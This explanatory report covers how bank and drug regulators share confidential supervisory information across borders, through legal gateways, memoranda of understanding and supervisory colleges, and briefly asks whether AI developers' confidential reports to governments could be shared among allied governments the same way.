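# How bank and drug regulators share confidential information across borders, and whether AI developers' reports could be shared the same way

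## Why the supervisors of a multinational bank need each other's information

Bank supervisors are public bodies, many of them central banks, that license banks, inspect their books and can order them to change their practices. Their powers largely end at the national border, but the biggest banks operate in dozens of countries, and there is no world supervisor to oversee them. National supervisors have therefore spent half a century working out understandings under which they share non-public information about the banks they have in common, provided the recipient promises to keep it secret. This practice is called cross-border supervisory cooperation. Drug regulators similarly share the trade secrets and inspection reports in their files.

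Most of the principles that bank supervisors share come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, an association of rich economies, set it up at the end of 1974, and it now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions. Its decisions have no legal force, as the Basel Committee (2026) acknowledges, and it relies on its members' commitments. A Basel rule that one supervisor should inform another is therefore an expectation among colleagues, and a country's secrecy law can override it.

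### One bank in three countries

A hypothetical bank, Tarn, has its headquarters in country A, a subsidiary in country B and a branch in country C. The subsidiary is a separate company under B's law, with its own capital, and Tarn owns all or most of its shares. The branch is legally part of Tarn itself, so a customer who deposits money there is lending to the bank in A. The supervisor in A, called the home supervisor, is responsible for overseeing the whole group. The supervisors in B and C, called host supervisors, are each responsible for the part of Tarn in their own country.

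Suppose all three countries forbid a bank to lend more than a quarter of its capital to any one borrower. Tarn has capital of 20 billion and has put 5 billion of it into the subsidiary. Head office lends 3 billion to a shipping company, the branch in C lends the same company 1.5 billion, and the subsidiary in B lends it 1 billion. The supervisor in B sees a loan worth 20% of the subsidiary's capital, which is within the limit. The supervisor in C sees a loan of 1.5 billion but has little to compare it with, because the capital behind a branch is held by the parent bank. The supervisor in A sees the parent bank's own books, which include the branch, and counts 4.5 billion, or 22.5% of the parent's capital. The group has lent the company 5.5 billion in total, which is 27.5% of the group's capital and over the limit, but a supervisor can discover this only by adding up all three loans.

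The remedy is consolidated supervision, which the Basel Committee's *Information sharing and cooperation* (2026) defines as a group-wide approach that covers all of a bank's risks, wherever the bank books them. The home supervisor is responsible for this and cannot do it without information from B and C.

Host supervisors have the opposite problem. Suppose the subsidiary in B collects more deposits than it lends out and places the surplus with its parent. B's supervisor sees a local bank that looks sound and has a large claim on its parent, but the value of that claim depends on loans in A that the supervisor has no power to inspect. The supervisor in C is even worse off, because nearly everything that determines whether the branch can repay its depositors happens elsewhere.

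The Basel Committee's *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983) divides responsibility among supervisors according to the legal form of each foreign establishment.

| | Solvency: do its assets cover its debts? | Liquidity: can it pay what falls due? |
|---|---|---|
| Branch | Mainly the home supervisor | Mainly the host supervisor |
| Subsidiary | Home and host supervisors jointly | Mainly the host supervisor |
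| Group as a whole | Home supervisor | Home supervisor |

A branch's solvency can't be separated from that of its parent bank, so the home supervisor takes the lead on it. The host supervisor takes the lead on the branch's liquidity because it knows the local money market, but the home supervisor also has to monitor liquidity because the parent often controls a branch's cash directly. Both supervisors share responsibility for a subsidiary, the host because the company exists under its country's law and the home supervisor because the subsidiary's losses can weaken the parent. The Committee intended several of these responsibilities to overlap.

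The duty to share information falls more heavily on the host supervisor than on the home supervisor. Under the 1983 principles, a host should immediately tell the home supervisor about any serious problem in the local establishment. The home supervisor should tell the host about problems at the parent that, in its own judgement, are likely to affect that establishment. In its 2026 guidance, the Basel Committee expects hosts to respond freely to any question from the home supervisor, whereas a host's need for information about the wider bank is subject to relevance, materiality and proportionality. The home supervisor does have one firm duty to the host, which is to report at once any suspicion about the integrity or management of the local operation.

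This imbalance matters most when the two supervisors differ on how important a subsidiary is. A subsidiary with 2% of Tarn's assets might hold a third of the deposits in B. It would look minor to the supervisor in A, even though its failure would be a national crisis in B. The Committee acknowledges that a home supervisor may not know how much a subsidiary matters locally, and advises the supervisors to discuss it.

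Each supervisor can get much of the information it needs from the bank itself. Parent banks should be able to get figures from their own foreign offices and hand them over, and the Committee describes other supervisors as only one source among several. But a home supervisor also has to verify what the bank reports about its foreign operations, and a bank in difficulty is an unreliable source on its own condition. A host supervisor can add information that the accounts leave out, such as the state of the local market and its own examiners' opinion of the people in charge.

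### Why supervisors keep it secret

An examiner's opinion is also the hardest thing to share. Such opinions are confidential supervisory information, the term for what a supervisor learns or concludes about a bank during oversight and may not publish. In August 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, proposed adding a category of that name to its rules. According to *Monthly Deposits* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the category would cover examination reports, supervisory correspondence, investigatory files, internal agency memoranda, testimony about supervision, and records of licensing and enforcement.

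Depositor runs are the oldest reason for the secrecy. A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw on demand and lends the money for years. If depositors learn that examiners have downgraded a bank, they have good reason to withdraw at once, since the first to withdraw get their money in full and the last may not. The bank must then sell assets quickly, at a loss. A run can make a bank fail within a week over a problem that the bank and its supervisor could have fixed in six months. A false rumour of a problem can have the same effect.

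Market abuse is a more ordinary worry. Anyone who knows an examiner's findings before shareholders do can sell the bank's shares, or bet against its bonds, at the expense of investors who do not, and the risk of this grows with each person given access.

Confidentiality also helps keep managers candid. A supervisor can compel a bank to produce documents, but much of what an examiner learns comes from managers who explain which numbers they distrust and which borrower worries them most. Managers who expect those remarks to reach a competitor or a plaintiff's lawyer will put less in writing and speak more carefully, with their own lawyers present. The danger of a run or of insider dealing fades as the information gets older, but releasing even a very old file can make managers less candid, because they care about how the supervisor will treat the next one.

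Not everyone agrees with how strictly supervisors guard this information. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American deposits, both proposed in 2026 to allow some disclosures without their prior approval. Morrison Foerster, in *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026), welcomed the change, saying that existing procedures cause significant friction for the agencies as well as for banks and their advisers. The firm acts for such clients, but the complaint is plausible, because a rule strict enough to reassure everyone also slows down people with a legitimate use for the information.

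All of these concerns grow when the information crosses a border. The supervisor receiving it has its own staff and answers to its own courts and legislature, which have no obligation to the supervisor that sent it. Many countries also have bank secrecy laws that protect customers, separate from any rule that protects the supervisor's conclusions. Those laws may forbid a host supervisor to pass on a depositor's name even when it is willing to share its opinion of the bank.

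### From the Concordat to the Core Principles

The Basel Committee was created after a bank failure that harmed banks in other countries. In June 1974 the West German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, and foreign banks that had paid it Deutschmarks that day did not get the dollars due in return. Herstatt was not a giant bank, but as the Bank of England observed in *International co-operation in banking supervision* (1977), relatively insignificant defaults by fringe institutions can have wide repercussions. The Committee first met in February 1975, and that September it issued its *Report on the supervision of banks' foreign establishments*, which soon became known as the Concordat. The report divided responsibility for branches, subsidiaries and joint ventures between home and host supervisors, to try to ensure that no foreign establishment escaped supervision.

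The 1983 principles replaced that text. By then the governors had accepted that supervisors cannot be satisfied that a bank is sound until they can examine its business worldwide, and the revision built consolidated supervision into the division of work between supervisors. The Basel Committee immediately recognised that this required access to information about foreign offices, which some countries' secrecy laws obstructed. A supplement in 1990 gave practical guidance on sharing information between supervisors.

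In July 1992, a year after supervisors in several countries shut the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), the Basel Committee made part of this advice firmer in its *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups*. Under these standards, every international bank should have a home supervisor capable of consolidated supervision, and a bank needs the consent of both its home and host supervisors before it opens abroad. Home supervisors should be able to gather information from their banks' foreign offices. If a host supervisor finds any of these standards unmet, it can restrict the bank or keep it out. If it admits the bank anyway, it becomes responsible for supervising the local operation on a stand-alone basis.

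The sanction gave supervisors a reason to cooperate, since the banks of a home supervisor that failed the test would be unwelcome abroad. But the Committee did not set a minimum standard for what supervisors tell each other. After reviewing the 1990 supplement, it concluded that what they share, and how much, must largely be decided case by case, with a commitment to best efforts. A home supervisor therefore gained a strong claim to information from its own bank's foreign offices, but a much weaker claim to the host supervisor's opinion of them. In its 1994 report *International Banking*, the US General Accounting Office, the audit arm of Congress, still described coordination between national supervisors as purely voluntary.

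Later work mostly aimed to make the voluntary part of this cooperation routine. Supervisors from offshore centres helped write a 1996 report on obstacles to consolidated supervision, which 140 countries endorsed. A year later the Basel Committee published the first edition of the Core Principles, its general standard for bank supervision. Several countries then asked for a model they could use when negotiating with a counterpart, and the Committee produced *Essential elements of a statement of cooperation between banking supervisors* (2001). It allowed anything from a document drafted by lawyers to an informal exchange of letters, and warned against too much detail because supervisors with very prescriptive agreements had found it harder to talk to each other. The Committee thought trust required that information "can flow with confidence in both directions".

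Two-party understandings work less well for a bank with subsidiaries in twenty countries. Supervisors of the largest groups had met in wider circles for decades, but according to the Basel Committee's *Principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2014), they formalised many of these circles as colleges only in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, and faster after it. One reason was Basel II, a set of capital rules published in 2004. It let banks calculate some of their capital requirements with internal models, and a bank might need several supervisors to approve the same model. Another reason was the crisis itself. The Committee's *Good Practice Principles on Supervisory Colleges* (2010) reports that some colleges became channels for information about contingency planning and crisis management after it. The 2014 principles revised the 2010 ones, and the Committee presented them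 as more realistic about how colleges typically function.

The current standard is the Basel Committee's *The Core Principles and assessment criteria* (2024). Two of its 29 principles deal directly with sharing information. Principle 3 calls for a framework for cooperation with foreign supervisors that protects confidential information. A supervisor may, but need not, share such information if it takes reasonable steps to establish that the recipient will use it only for supervision and keep it confidential. Principle 13 goes further for supervisors of the same bank. Home and host supervisors should share their assessments of the entities they oversee, and the home supervisor should set up a college of supervisors for any group with material cross-border operations.

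These principles carry more weight than the guidance on colleges because international assessors use them to judge national supervisory regimes, and under Principle 3 they look for evidence that the arrangements work in practice. European Union law requires the supervisor responsible for a group to establish a college. Elsewhere, colleges rest mainly on agreement. Most recently, in February 2026, the Committee published a draft consolidated edition of its guidelines, which cut the volume of guidance by about three quarters and deliberately added no new expectations.

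### The instruments, and the case of AI

Bank supervisors now rely on two main instruments. A memorandum of understanding (MoU) is a written, usually non-binding statement of how two or more authorities will share and protect information, and it can cover every bank they have in common. A supervisory college is a standing group of the home and host supervisors of one banking group. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory colleges* (2026) counts letters, calls and emails between a college's members as part of the college, and notes that colleges generally do not make decisions. Drug regulators use a confidentiality commitment, a written promise by one regulator to protect the non-public information a foreign counterpart sends it.

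Governments face a comparable problem with artificial intelligence. A few companies in one or two countries develop the most advanced models, and people use those models almost everywhere. Some developers give non-public reports on their models, on incidents or on their internal use of AI to one government at a time. The government that receives a report is in roughly the position of Tarn's home supervisor, and its allies are closer to the position of the supervisor in C. Some allies have less power than that supervisor, because a developer can reach a country's users over the internet without opening an office there that local authorities could inspect or refuse to license. Could those allies see the reports under promises like the ones that bank and drug regulators make to each other, and would developers still write the reports as frankly if they did?

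## The legal permission to share and the promises that go with it

A bank supervisor that wants to send a confidential report abroad needs a legal gateway, which is a legal provision that lets it disclose information it must otherwise keep secret. It will usually also want the recipient to promise secrecy, and the two supervisors normally write that promise into a memorandum of understanding (MoU). But an MoU can't authorize a disclosure that the law doesn't allow. The Basel Committee acknowledges this in the model statement of cooperation attached to its 2014 principles on supervisory colleges, and it expects supervisors to tell each other about any legal restrictions when they agree on a text.

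To see which rules apply at each step, suppose that Tarn, the hypothetical bank, has its headquarters in the United States, its subsidiary in Ireland and its branch in London. The OCC is the home supervisor. Its examiners review how Tarn controls large loans and write a report criticising the lending to the shipping company.

### From the bank to its home supervisor

During the examination, the OCC asks for a memo in which Tarn's lawyers estimate how much the bank would recover if the shipping company defaulted. American law treats such a memo as privileged, so an opponent in a lawsuit cannot demand it. But a client who shows a privileged document to an outsider normally loses the privilege. Without a special rule, Tarn would have to choose between satisfying its supervisor and keeping the memo from the shipping company's lawyers.

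Under section 1828(x) of title 12 of the United States Code, a bank that gives information to a supervisor in the course of supervision can still claim any privilege over it against everyone else, as the law firm Lathrop GPM explains in *Protection for Privileged Information Disclosed to CFPB Clarified*. The section's wording, quoted in JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It*, covers submissions to a "foreign banking authority", so Tarn could give the same memo to the supervisor in London and still withhold it from an opponent in an American court. The section preserves privileges under American federal and state law, but an English or Irish court would apply its own rules.

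The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of information from a bank examination report* makes it a crime for an examiner to reveal the names of a bank's borrowers, or the collateral for their loans, to unauthorised people. It does not mention the examiner's opinion of the bank's managers. Other rules protect such opinions, and they apply when the report leaves the OCC.

### From the home supervisor to a host supervisor

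The OCC now wants to send its report to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks in the United Kingdom. Its legal permission comes from section 3109 of title 12 of the U.S. Code, *Cooperation with foreign supervisors*, which Congress enacted in December 1991, five months after supervisors closed BCCI. The section overrides any other law that would prevent the disclosure, but it sets two conditions. The OCC must determine that the disclosure is appropriate and will not prejudice the interests of the United States. It must also obtain, "to the extent necessary", the foreign authority's agreement to keep the information confidential as far as the applicable law allows.

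Both conditions leave a great deal to the agency's judgement. The section also allows the OCC to share information but doesn't require it to, and gives foreign supervisors no right to appeal a refusal. Two of the other agencies have slightly limited their own discretion. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), under the eCFR's *Disclosure of supervisory information to foreign supervisors*, must find a disclosure appropriate specifically "for bank supervisory or regulatory purposes". The Federal Reserve has a rule in the same words, which BankersOnline's *Disclosure of supervisory information to foreign supervisors* reproduces. The FDIC's rule also preserves privilege when the agency itself sends information abroad. Without that protection, a bank's lawyers would worry about losing privilege, because the bank can't control where its supervisor sends the memo.

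The PRA might not receive the whole report. In its 2026 guidance on information sharing, the Basel Committee classes examination reports as judgemental information that supervisors may exchange. But its examples for banks that use internal models include only the relevant sections of those reports. The OCC could send only the chapter on large loans.

British law applies to the report once it reaches London. Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, Section 348* (2000), information about anyone's business that the PRA receives for its official functions is confidential. The PRA may not disclose it without the consent of the person who supplied it and, if different, the person it concerns. For the report on Tarn, the PRA would need consent from both the OCC and Tarn, and probably from the shipping company for the passages about its loans. The ban also binds former employees, contractors,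 outside experts, and anyone who obtains the information from them, directly or indirectly. It does not cover information already lawfully made public, or summaries from which nobody could identify a particular person.

If the PRA had to collect all these consents each time, it could hardly cooperate with anyone. Section 349 of the same Act therefore allows disclosures that help public authorities do their work, if regulations permit them. The regulations list the bodies that may give and receive confidential information. The government amends these lists from time to time, as it did in *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Disclosure of Confidential Information) (Amendment)* (2014). British law therefore has a broad ban with listed exceptions, while American law gives an agency broad discretion.

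### A report going the other way

European Union law takes a third approach, which depends on how strong the recipient's own secrecy rules are. Suppose the Irish supervisor has examined Tarn's subsidiary and the OCC, which needs to add up the group's loans, asks for the findings. The EU's main law on bank supervision is the Capital Requirements Directive. Its Article 53, *Professional secrecy*, requires everyone who works or has worked for a supervisor, as well as its auditors and experts, to keep confidential information secret. Except in cases covered by criminal law, they may disclose it only in a summary or aggregate form that does not identify individual banks.

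Article 55, *Cooperation agreements*, lets member states agree to exchange information with supervisors outside the EU. Secrecy requirements at least equivalent to those in Article 53 must protect the information, and the exchange must be only for the foreign supervisor's own supervisory tasks. If the Irish supervisor's file includes material from the French supervisor, the Irish supervisor needs the French supervisor's express agreement before sending that material to a US supervisor.

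Somebody has to decide which countries' secrecy rules are good enough. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, assesses them so that each national supervisor doesn't have to start from nothing. The EBA's *Principles for the assessment of confidentiality and professional secrecy* (2022) are a checklist with four parts:

- The foreign law should make clear what information counts as confidential.
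- It should impose a duty of secrecy on everyone who works for the supervisor, including outside auditors and experts, and the duty should continue after they leave.
- It should limit the purposes for which the supervisor can use the information.
- It should allow disclosure only to specified recipients in clearly defined circumstances.

The assessors match each part to particular provisions of foreign law. In its December 2025 guidelines, the EBA (2025) found the British regime equivalent, citing sections 348, 349 and 352, the last of which makes unauthorised disclosure an offence. The UK applied the directive itself until the end of 2020 and is now listed as a foreign country. The EBA also confirmed equivalence for the bank supervisors of China and Peru. Its finding for Australia's financial intelligence agency covers only the EU's rules against money laundering. EU supervisors should treat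 the listed authorities as equivalent, and any supervisor that does not must give the EBA its reasons.

China and the UK have both been found equivalent, which suggests that political closeness has little to do with the finding. It depends mainly on the written rules, and the published tables cite statutes, staff codes and penalties without recording how often officials have broken them. A finding of equivalence does not entitle the foreign supervisor to anything. The EBA leaves open whether an EU supervisor should sign an agreement with a listed authority or invite it into a college. According to the EBA's *CRD Equivalence*, a foreign supervisor can join a college only if all the EU supervisors concerned consider its rules equivalent, so any one of them can keep it out.

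### What the recipient promises

The Basel Committee has three tests for a prospective partner, and kept them in its 2026 guidance on colleges. *Materiality* means that the two countries have, or expect to have, enough cross-border banking business to justify an agreement. *Equivalence* means that each country's law protects information as well as the other's does. *Reliability* means that the partner can protect and share information in practice, given the credibility of its country's courts and politicians and its own record as a regulator. A country with a well-drafted secrecy law could pass the equivalence test but fail on reliability if, for instance, ministers routinely read the supervisor's files.

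If the partner passes, the two supervisors can start from the model statement that the Basel Committee updated after 2010. The statement first covers licensing. When Tarn applies to open in London, the PRA should tell the OCC without delay. If asked, the OCC should report whether Tarn substantially complies with banking law and whether its management and controls are adequate to run the new office. The two supervisors should also share what they know about the fitness of the proposed directors, as far as their laws permit.

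After the office opens, each supervisor should tell the other about material developments and concerns. The statement also provides for advance notice of enforcement, so if the PRA plans to fine the London branch, it should warn the OCC first where practicable and legal. The fine could surprise the market, and the OCC may need to prepare for questions or check whether other offices have the same fault. Requests for information should normally be in writing, but in an emergency a supervisor can telephone and confirm later.

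The inspection clause is more delicate because it involves one country's officials working on another's territory. Before deciding on a visit, the home supervisor should read the host's own examination reports, which may make the visit unnecessary. If it still wants to visit, it should tell the host the purpose and scope, and the host should allow it in. Afterwards, the inspectors and the host should compare their findings. The Basel Committee's 2026 guidance adds some protection for the host, which can accompany the inspectors, warn them that access to customer records is restricted, and obtain an undertaking that they will use what they find for specific supervisory purposes. For joint inspections, the Committee suggests that the host's own staff could examine the sensitive portions so that the visitors never see customers' names.

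The confidentiality clauses apply to everything the two share. The recipient must take all possible steps to keep the information confidential, its employees must have a duty of secrecy, and it may use the information only for lawful supervisory purposes. The restriction on use would stop the PRA from giving the report on Tarn to the tax authorities, even if British law had a gateway for it. Criminal law can override this restriction. The Committee recognises that a home supervisor that discovers a serious crime during a foreign inspection may have to tell its own prosecutors at once. It should then tell the host what it intends to do, but it doesn't need the host's permission.

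According to the *Online Appendix for "The Economics of Supranational Bank Supervision"*, countries have largely followed the Committee's essential elements in their signed agreements, although nothing obliges them to. The appendix identifies four elements in the standard MoU: information sharing, help with inspections, protection of the shared information, and ongoing coordination. Some countries have signed separate MoUs for crises, under which they exchange information that they would not share in normal times.

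### When someone else asks for the report

Suppose Tarn applies to open a branch in Singapore, and the supervisor there asks the PRA for the OCC's report. Under the model statement, the PRA should first consult the OCC and seek its agreement, a rule known as originator's consent. The OCC can attach conditions, and it will want to know whether the supervisor in Singapore can keep the report secret. Without this rule, the OCC could assess British law and reliability before sharing the report, and the PRA could then pass it to someone the OCC had never assessed.

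The model's wording does not expressly bar a recipient from going ahead after it has sought agreement and failed to get it. EU law is stricter. According to the EBA, a supervisor may pass another member state's information to certain kinds of body only with that state's express agreement. These include authorities that investigate breaches of company law, authorities that oversee auditors, and parliamentary committees of inquiry. Consent can also be limited to a specific purpose, so a supervisor could let an inquiry read a file on a failed bank but not use it for anything else.

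Compelled disclosure is the release of shared information because a court, legislature or access law requires it. Under the model statement, a supervisor facing such a demand should promptly tell the originator what it must release and in what circumstances. If the originator insists, the supervisor should use its best endeavours to keep the information confidential, as far as the law permits. It should also have warned its partners beforehand about the kinds of demand it might face.

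How much protection the law permits can depend on who wrote the report. If a shareholder suing Tarn asks an American court for the OCC's own report, the OCC can invoke the bank examination privilege, a protection for supervisors' opinions that courts can set aside. As the law firm K&L Gates explains, courts generally weigh five factors:

- how relevant the evidence is;
- whether other evidence is available;
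- how serious the case is;
- what part the government played in it;
- whether disclosure would make government employees less frank.

The OCC may win or lose, and neither it nor Tarn can be sure in advance.

The Irish supervisor's report has firmer protection in the same court. Since 2006, under section 3109 of the U.S. Code, nobody can compel a federal banking agency to disclose information from a foreign supervisor if two conditions hold. The foreign supervisor must have determined in good faith, and stated in writing, that public disclosure would violate its own laws. The agency must also have obtained the information under an MoU or similar arrangement, or under its own established procedures. The protection also covers requests under the Freedom of Information Act, the U.S. law on public access to government records. An Irish official who sends a file without the written statement could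 therefore lose a protection that takes almost no effort to obtain.

The section has two exceptions. An American agency can't use it to withhold information from an authorised committee of Congress, and must still comply with court orders in cases that the United States or the agency itself has brought. The EU restricts its own parliaments more. Under the EBA's principles, a parliamentary inquiry needs a precise legal mandate to scrutinise supervisors, can receive only the information it strictly needs, and must keep that information secret. If the file came from another member state, the inquiry also needs the originator's consent. Congress doesn't need a European supervisor's consent to obtain a report that the supervisor sent to an American agency.

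EU secrecy rules also have exceptions. One lets authorities communicate or use confidential information for criminal proceedings and sanctions, as the Court of Justice of the European Union explained in *Case C-358/16* when interpreting a similar exception in a securities directive. Once a bank is bankrupt or in compulsory liquidation, Article 53 also allows confidential information to be disclosed in civil or commercial proceedings, unless it concerns third parties who tried to rescue the bank. By then the danger of a run has passed, and creditors have a strong claim to know what happened. But an examiner writing about a weak bank has to consider that the report could be used as evidence within a year or two.

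### A promise that no court enforces

MoUs are usually not legally binding. The Basel Committee calls them a "promise of intent". If a PRA employee leaked the OCC's report to a newspaper, the OCC could not sue the PRA for breaking a non-binding MoU. The OCC could complain and ask for an investigation. It could also ask the British authorities to prosecute the employee under section 352, but they would decide whether to do so.

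This is one reason supervisors care so much about equivalence. The recipient's own law sets the sanctions for a breach, and they apply to individuals. The EBA records them for every authority it assesses, and for Peru, Serbia and Montenegro they include sanctions under the criminal code. These sanctions work fairly well against a careless or corrupt official. They are much less useful if the recipient's government itself decided to release the information, since it is unlikely to prosecute anyone for carrying out its decision.

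The OCC's strongest remedy is to stop sharing. Its gateway is discretionary, so it can refuse the next request without giving a reason, or it can send summaries where it used to send full reports. Other supervisors may hear of the leak and reassess the PRA's reliability. But retaliation has a cost for the OCC as well, because it needs the PRA's information about Tarn's London branch. A supervisor would probably put up with a small breach by an important partner, and cut off completely only a partner it could do without. (Actual leaks, and how partners responded to them, come later.)

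Supervisors have good reasons to prefer MoUs to treaties. A treaty can take governments years to negotiate and ratify, while two heads of supervision can sign an MoU on their own authority and revise it when a bank changes its structure. A binding duty to share might also force a supervisor to keep sending information to a partner it no longer trusted. And a supervisor can't promise absolute secrecy when its courts and legislature can order it to disclose. The OCC, for example, can't promise to withhold information that Congress orders it to hand over. To do their best within the law is about all most supervisors can promise.

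A non-binding MoU can still have legal effects. Under section 3109, an MoU is one way for a foreign supervisor's report to qualify for protection from American litigants. The MoU need not be enforceable, because the protection comes from the statute. Countries could do the same in other fields by combining a flexible promise between agencies with a firm rule against disclosure in each country's own law.

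An MoU isn't strictly essential either. The Basel Committee doesn't want the lack of one to hinder sharing that the law already allows. When some members of a college have no MoU with each other, they can amend existing MoUs or sign a confidentiality agreement that covers only that college.

### Forty-five texts or one

If every member of a group of *n* authorities signs a bilateral agreement with every other member, the group needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreements. Ten authorities need 45, and an eleventh adds ten more. A single multilateral agreement would serve the same purpose, and a new member would only have to sign it.

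In practice, coverage is far from complete. The *Online Appendix for "The Economics of Supranational Bank Supervision"* lists 93 countries, which make 4,278 possible pairs. By 2013 Germany had agreements with 40% of its possible partners, the United Kingdom with 37% and the United States with 24%, while Egypt and Tunisia had none. These figures include college agreements and shared supranational supervisors as well as MoUs. A missing agreement isn't necessarily a failure, since two countries with no banks in common would not pass the materiality test.

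Securities regulators, who police stock markets, chose a single multilateral MoU. A typical request concerns a suspected insider dealer who traded through an account in another country. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), their international body, adopted the MoU in 2002, and more than 120 authorities have since signed it. An applicant must first show that its law lets it obtain the records an investigator would need, such as bank and brokerage records and the identities of the people behind an account, and share them with the other signatories. Experts from existing signatories check the application, and if the applicant's law falls short, it must be changed before the authority can become a full signatory. Each applicant is therefore checked once for all signatories, whereas under a bilateral system each partner has to do its own checking. Governments that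 want their regulators to join also have a reason to reform their secrecy laws, while a small country has less to gain from changing its law for any one bilateral partner.

The single multilateral text suits securities regulators partly because of what they exchange. An investigator asks for particular records about past trades and usually doesn't need the other regulator's opinion. Bank supervisors exchange judgements about banks that are still open, and a leak could start a run, so they have more reason to choose their partners and to tell some of them more than others. A signatory to a multilateral text accepts every other member on the same terms, including members it would not have chosen.

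The EU's equivalence list is a compromise between the two systems. The EBA assesses a foreign authority's secrecy law once, on behalf of all EU supervisors, but each supervisor still decides whether to sign an agreement and what to send. The Basel Committee also designed its model statement so that more than two supervisors can adopt it together, for example all the members of one bank's supervisory college.

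## How a supervisory college works

A bilateral MoU lets the OCC and the PRA talk about Tarn. To bring together everyone who supervises part of the bank, the home supervisor sets up a college. The Basel Committee's *Progress report on the implementation of principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2017) lists 65 banks that had colleges in June 2017, set up by supervisors in 20 countries. The banks ranged from JPMorgan Chase and HSBC to private banks in Luxembourg. Wells Fargo had no college because it did most of its business in the United States, although regulators classed it as one of the world's systemically important banks.

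### Who gets in

Suppose Tarn now has offices in twenty countries. In a college, its home supervisor, the OCC, would share that role with the Federal Reserve, which oversees American banking groups as a whole. Together they would have to decide which of the nineteen host supervisors to invite.

The Basel Committee leaves the home supervisor to decide which host supervisors join the college. One criterion is how much of the group's risk sits in the host country, but a small office can also count if it manages a whole region or runs risk management for the group. The Committee also suggests considering the bank's importance to the host country: its share of the local market, its part in the financial infrastructure, and whether the host supervisor has classed it as systemically important. A host supervisor could be included on these grounds even if the subsidiary it oversees is vital to the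 host country but minor for Tarn. If a host supervisor asks why it was left out, the home supervisor should explain.

Inviting all nineteen would avoid such conversations, but the Basel Committee warns that the size of a college can be "inversely proportional to the effective sharing of information among members". There are probably at least two reasons. The OCC can send all nineteen hosts only a paper that it may lawfully show to each of them, so the host with the weakest secrecy rules limits what the others receive. People are also more guarded in a large meeting. An examiner who would tell four familiar colleagues that Tarn's head of lending can't handle the job might not say so to a room of forty.

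A bank with only a few important host supervisors can manage with a single college. For a larger bank, the home supervisor often sets up a core college of the supervisors responsible for the main risk-taking parts of the group, and a universal college that includes most or all of the others. The core colleges in the Basel Committee's 2017 case studies had between three and ten members, though a core college can have as few as two.

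Some home supervisors add groups for particular purposes. The Committee calls these groups variable structures, and they might bring together the supervisors in one region, or those most exposed to one kind of risk. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, for example, set up a regional college for HSBC's Hong Kong subsidiary, alongside the college that the PRA runs for the whole group. Whatever the structure, the home supervisor should tell the other members about any outcome that may affect them.

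The Committee's 2014 principles and 2017 survey give a rough picture of what each tier sees:

| Material | Core college | Universal college |
|---|---|---|
| Overview of the group's risks | Yes | Yes |
| Governance and internal controls | Yes | Yes |
| Home supervisor's detailed risk assessment | Generally | Less often |
| Capital and liquidity plans | Yes | Sometimes withheld |
| Recovery plan for a crisis | Often | Less often |
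| Pay practices | Seldom | Seldom |

Hosts outside both tiers depend on bilateral contacts, occasional workshops and whatever summaries the home supervisor chooses to send.

### A year in Tarn's college

Well before the annual meeting, the OCC asks the host supervisors which risks worry them and what they plan to examine, then drafts an agenda. It puts the agenda and papers on a secure website that only members can open. Many home supervisors have built such sites, and the Basel Committee encourages others to consider them. The OCC also keeps an up-to-date list of contacts at each authority.

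Each host supervisor then assesses its own part of Tarn. The PRA describes the London branch's lending and controls, and the Irish supervisor does the same for the subsidiary. The OCC shares its view of the whole group and revises it in light of their assessments. It can now add up the three loans to the shipping company.

The Committee calls this a coordinated risk assessment. In 2017 the vast majority of home supervisors told the Committee that their colleges did some version of it. Some colleges only discussed the risks at a meeting, while others compiled written contributions or inspected the bank together. The hosts' contributions also show the home supervisor whether local offices follow head office's policies, which is hard to judge from headquarters.

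The meeting usually lasts a day or two. Core colleges of the largest banks should meet in person at least once a year, and each authority should send someone senior who knows the bank. Tarn's managers attend part of the meeting to present the bank's strategy, risk appetite and financial outlook, and to answer the supervisors' questions. This gives hosts that normally deal with local managers direct access to the people who run the group. If Tarn owns a large insurer, the OCC might also invite the insurance supervisor.

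The supervisors then discuss the bank among themselves and agree on what to tell it. The OCC speaks to head office and each host speaks to the managers in its own country, so they need a consistent message. If the OCC told head office to reduce the shipping loans while the PRA told the London branch that its lending was fine, Tarn could use one opinion to resist the other. The college may also keep some findings from the bank, either by choice or because secrecy law requires it.

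Afterwards, the OCC records what the members agreed and who will do it. It might note that its examiners and the PRA's will review the London loan files together in the autumn. Joint work saves Tarn from answering the same questions twice, but each regulator keeps its own responsibilities. If the autumn review misses a bad loan, the PRA can't excuse itself by saying the OCC was in charge. The OCC should also ask members how useful the meeting was, and send the main points to hosts that weren't there.

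The Basel Committee wants college members to hear about any material problem as soon as practical, because members who shared information only at the annual meeting would often be out of date. It recommends calls and newsletters between meetings. At least one home supervisor sends host supervisors a quarterly newsletter covering the bank's strategy, finances, risks and recent audits. A host that supervises only one small branch could find such a newsletter more useful than attending a large meeting.

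### Joint decisions in the European Union

Outside the EU, the members of Tarn's college would each use their own powers as they saw fit after meeting. The EU requires more of its supervisors. Suppose instead that Tarn has its headquarters in Sweden, subsidiaries in Poland and Hungary, and a branch in London. The Swedish supervisor must then set up a college under *Article 116 Colleges of supervisors* of the Capital Requirements Directive, and the EBA takes part as if it were one of the supervisors.

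The detailed rules are in two European Commission regulations, which replaced a pair from 2016 and took effect on 28 August 2025, as Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reported. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/791* (2025) governs membership and what the members must share, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/790* (2025) sets out the procedure.

The Swedish supervisor first draws up a map of the group, which it must update at least once a year. The map lists Tarn's offices, their supervisors and their importance, including whether a subsidiary holds more than 2% of a member state's deposits or more than 1% of the group's assets. The Swedish supervisor must invite the Polish and Hungarian supervisors to join the college, however small the subsidiaries are, so it has much less discretion than the Basel Committee allows a home supervisor.

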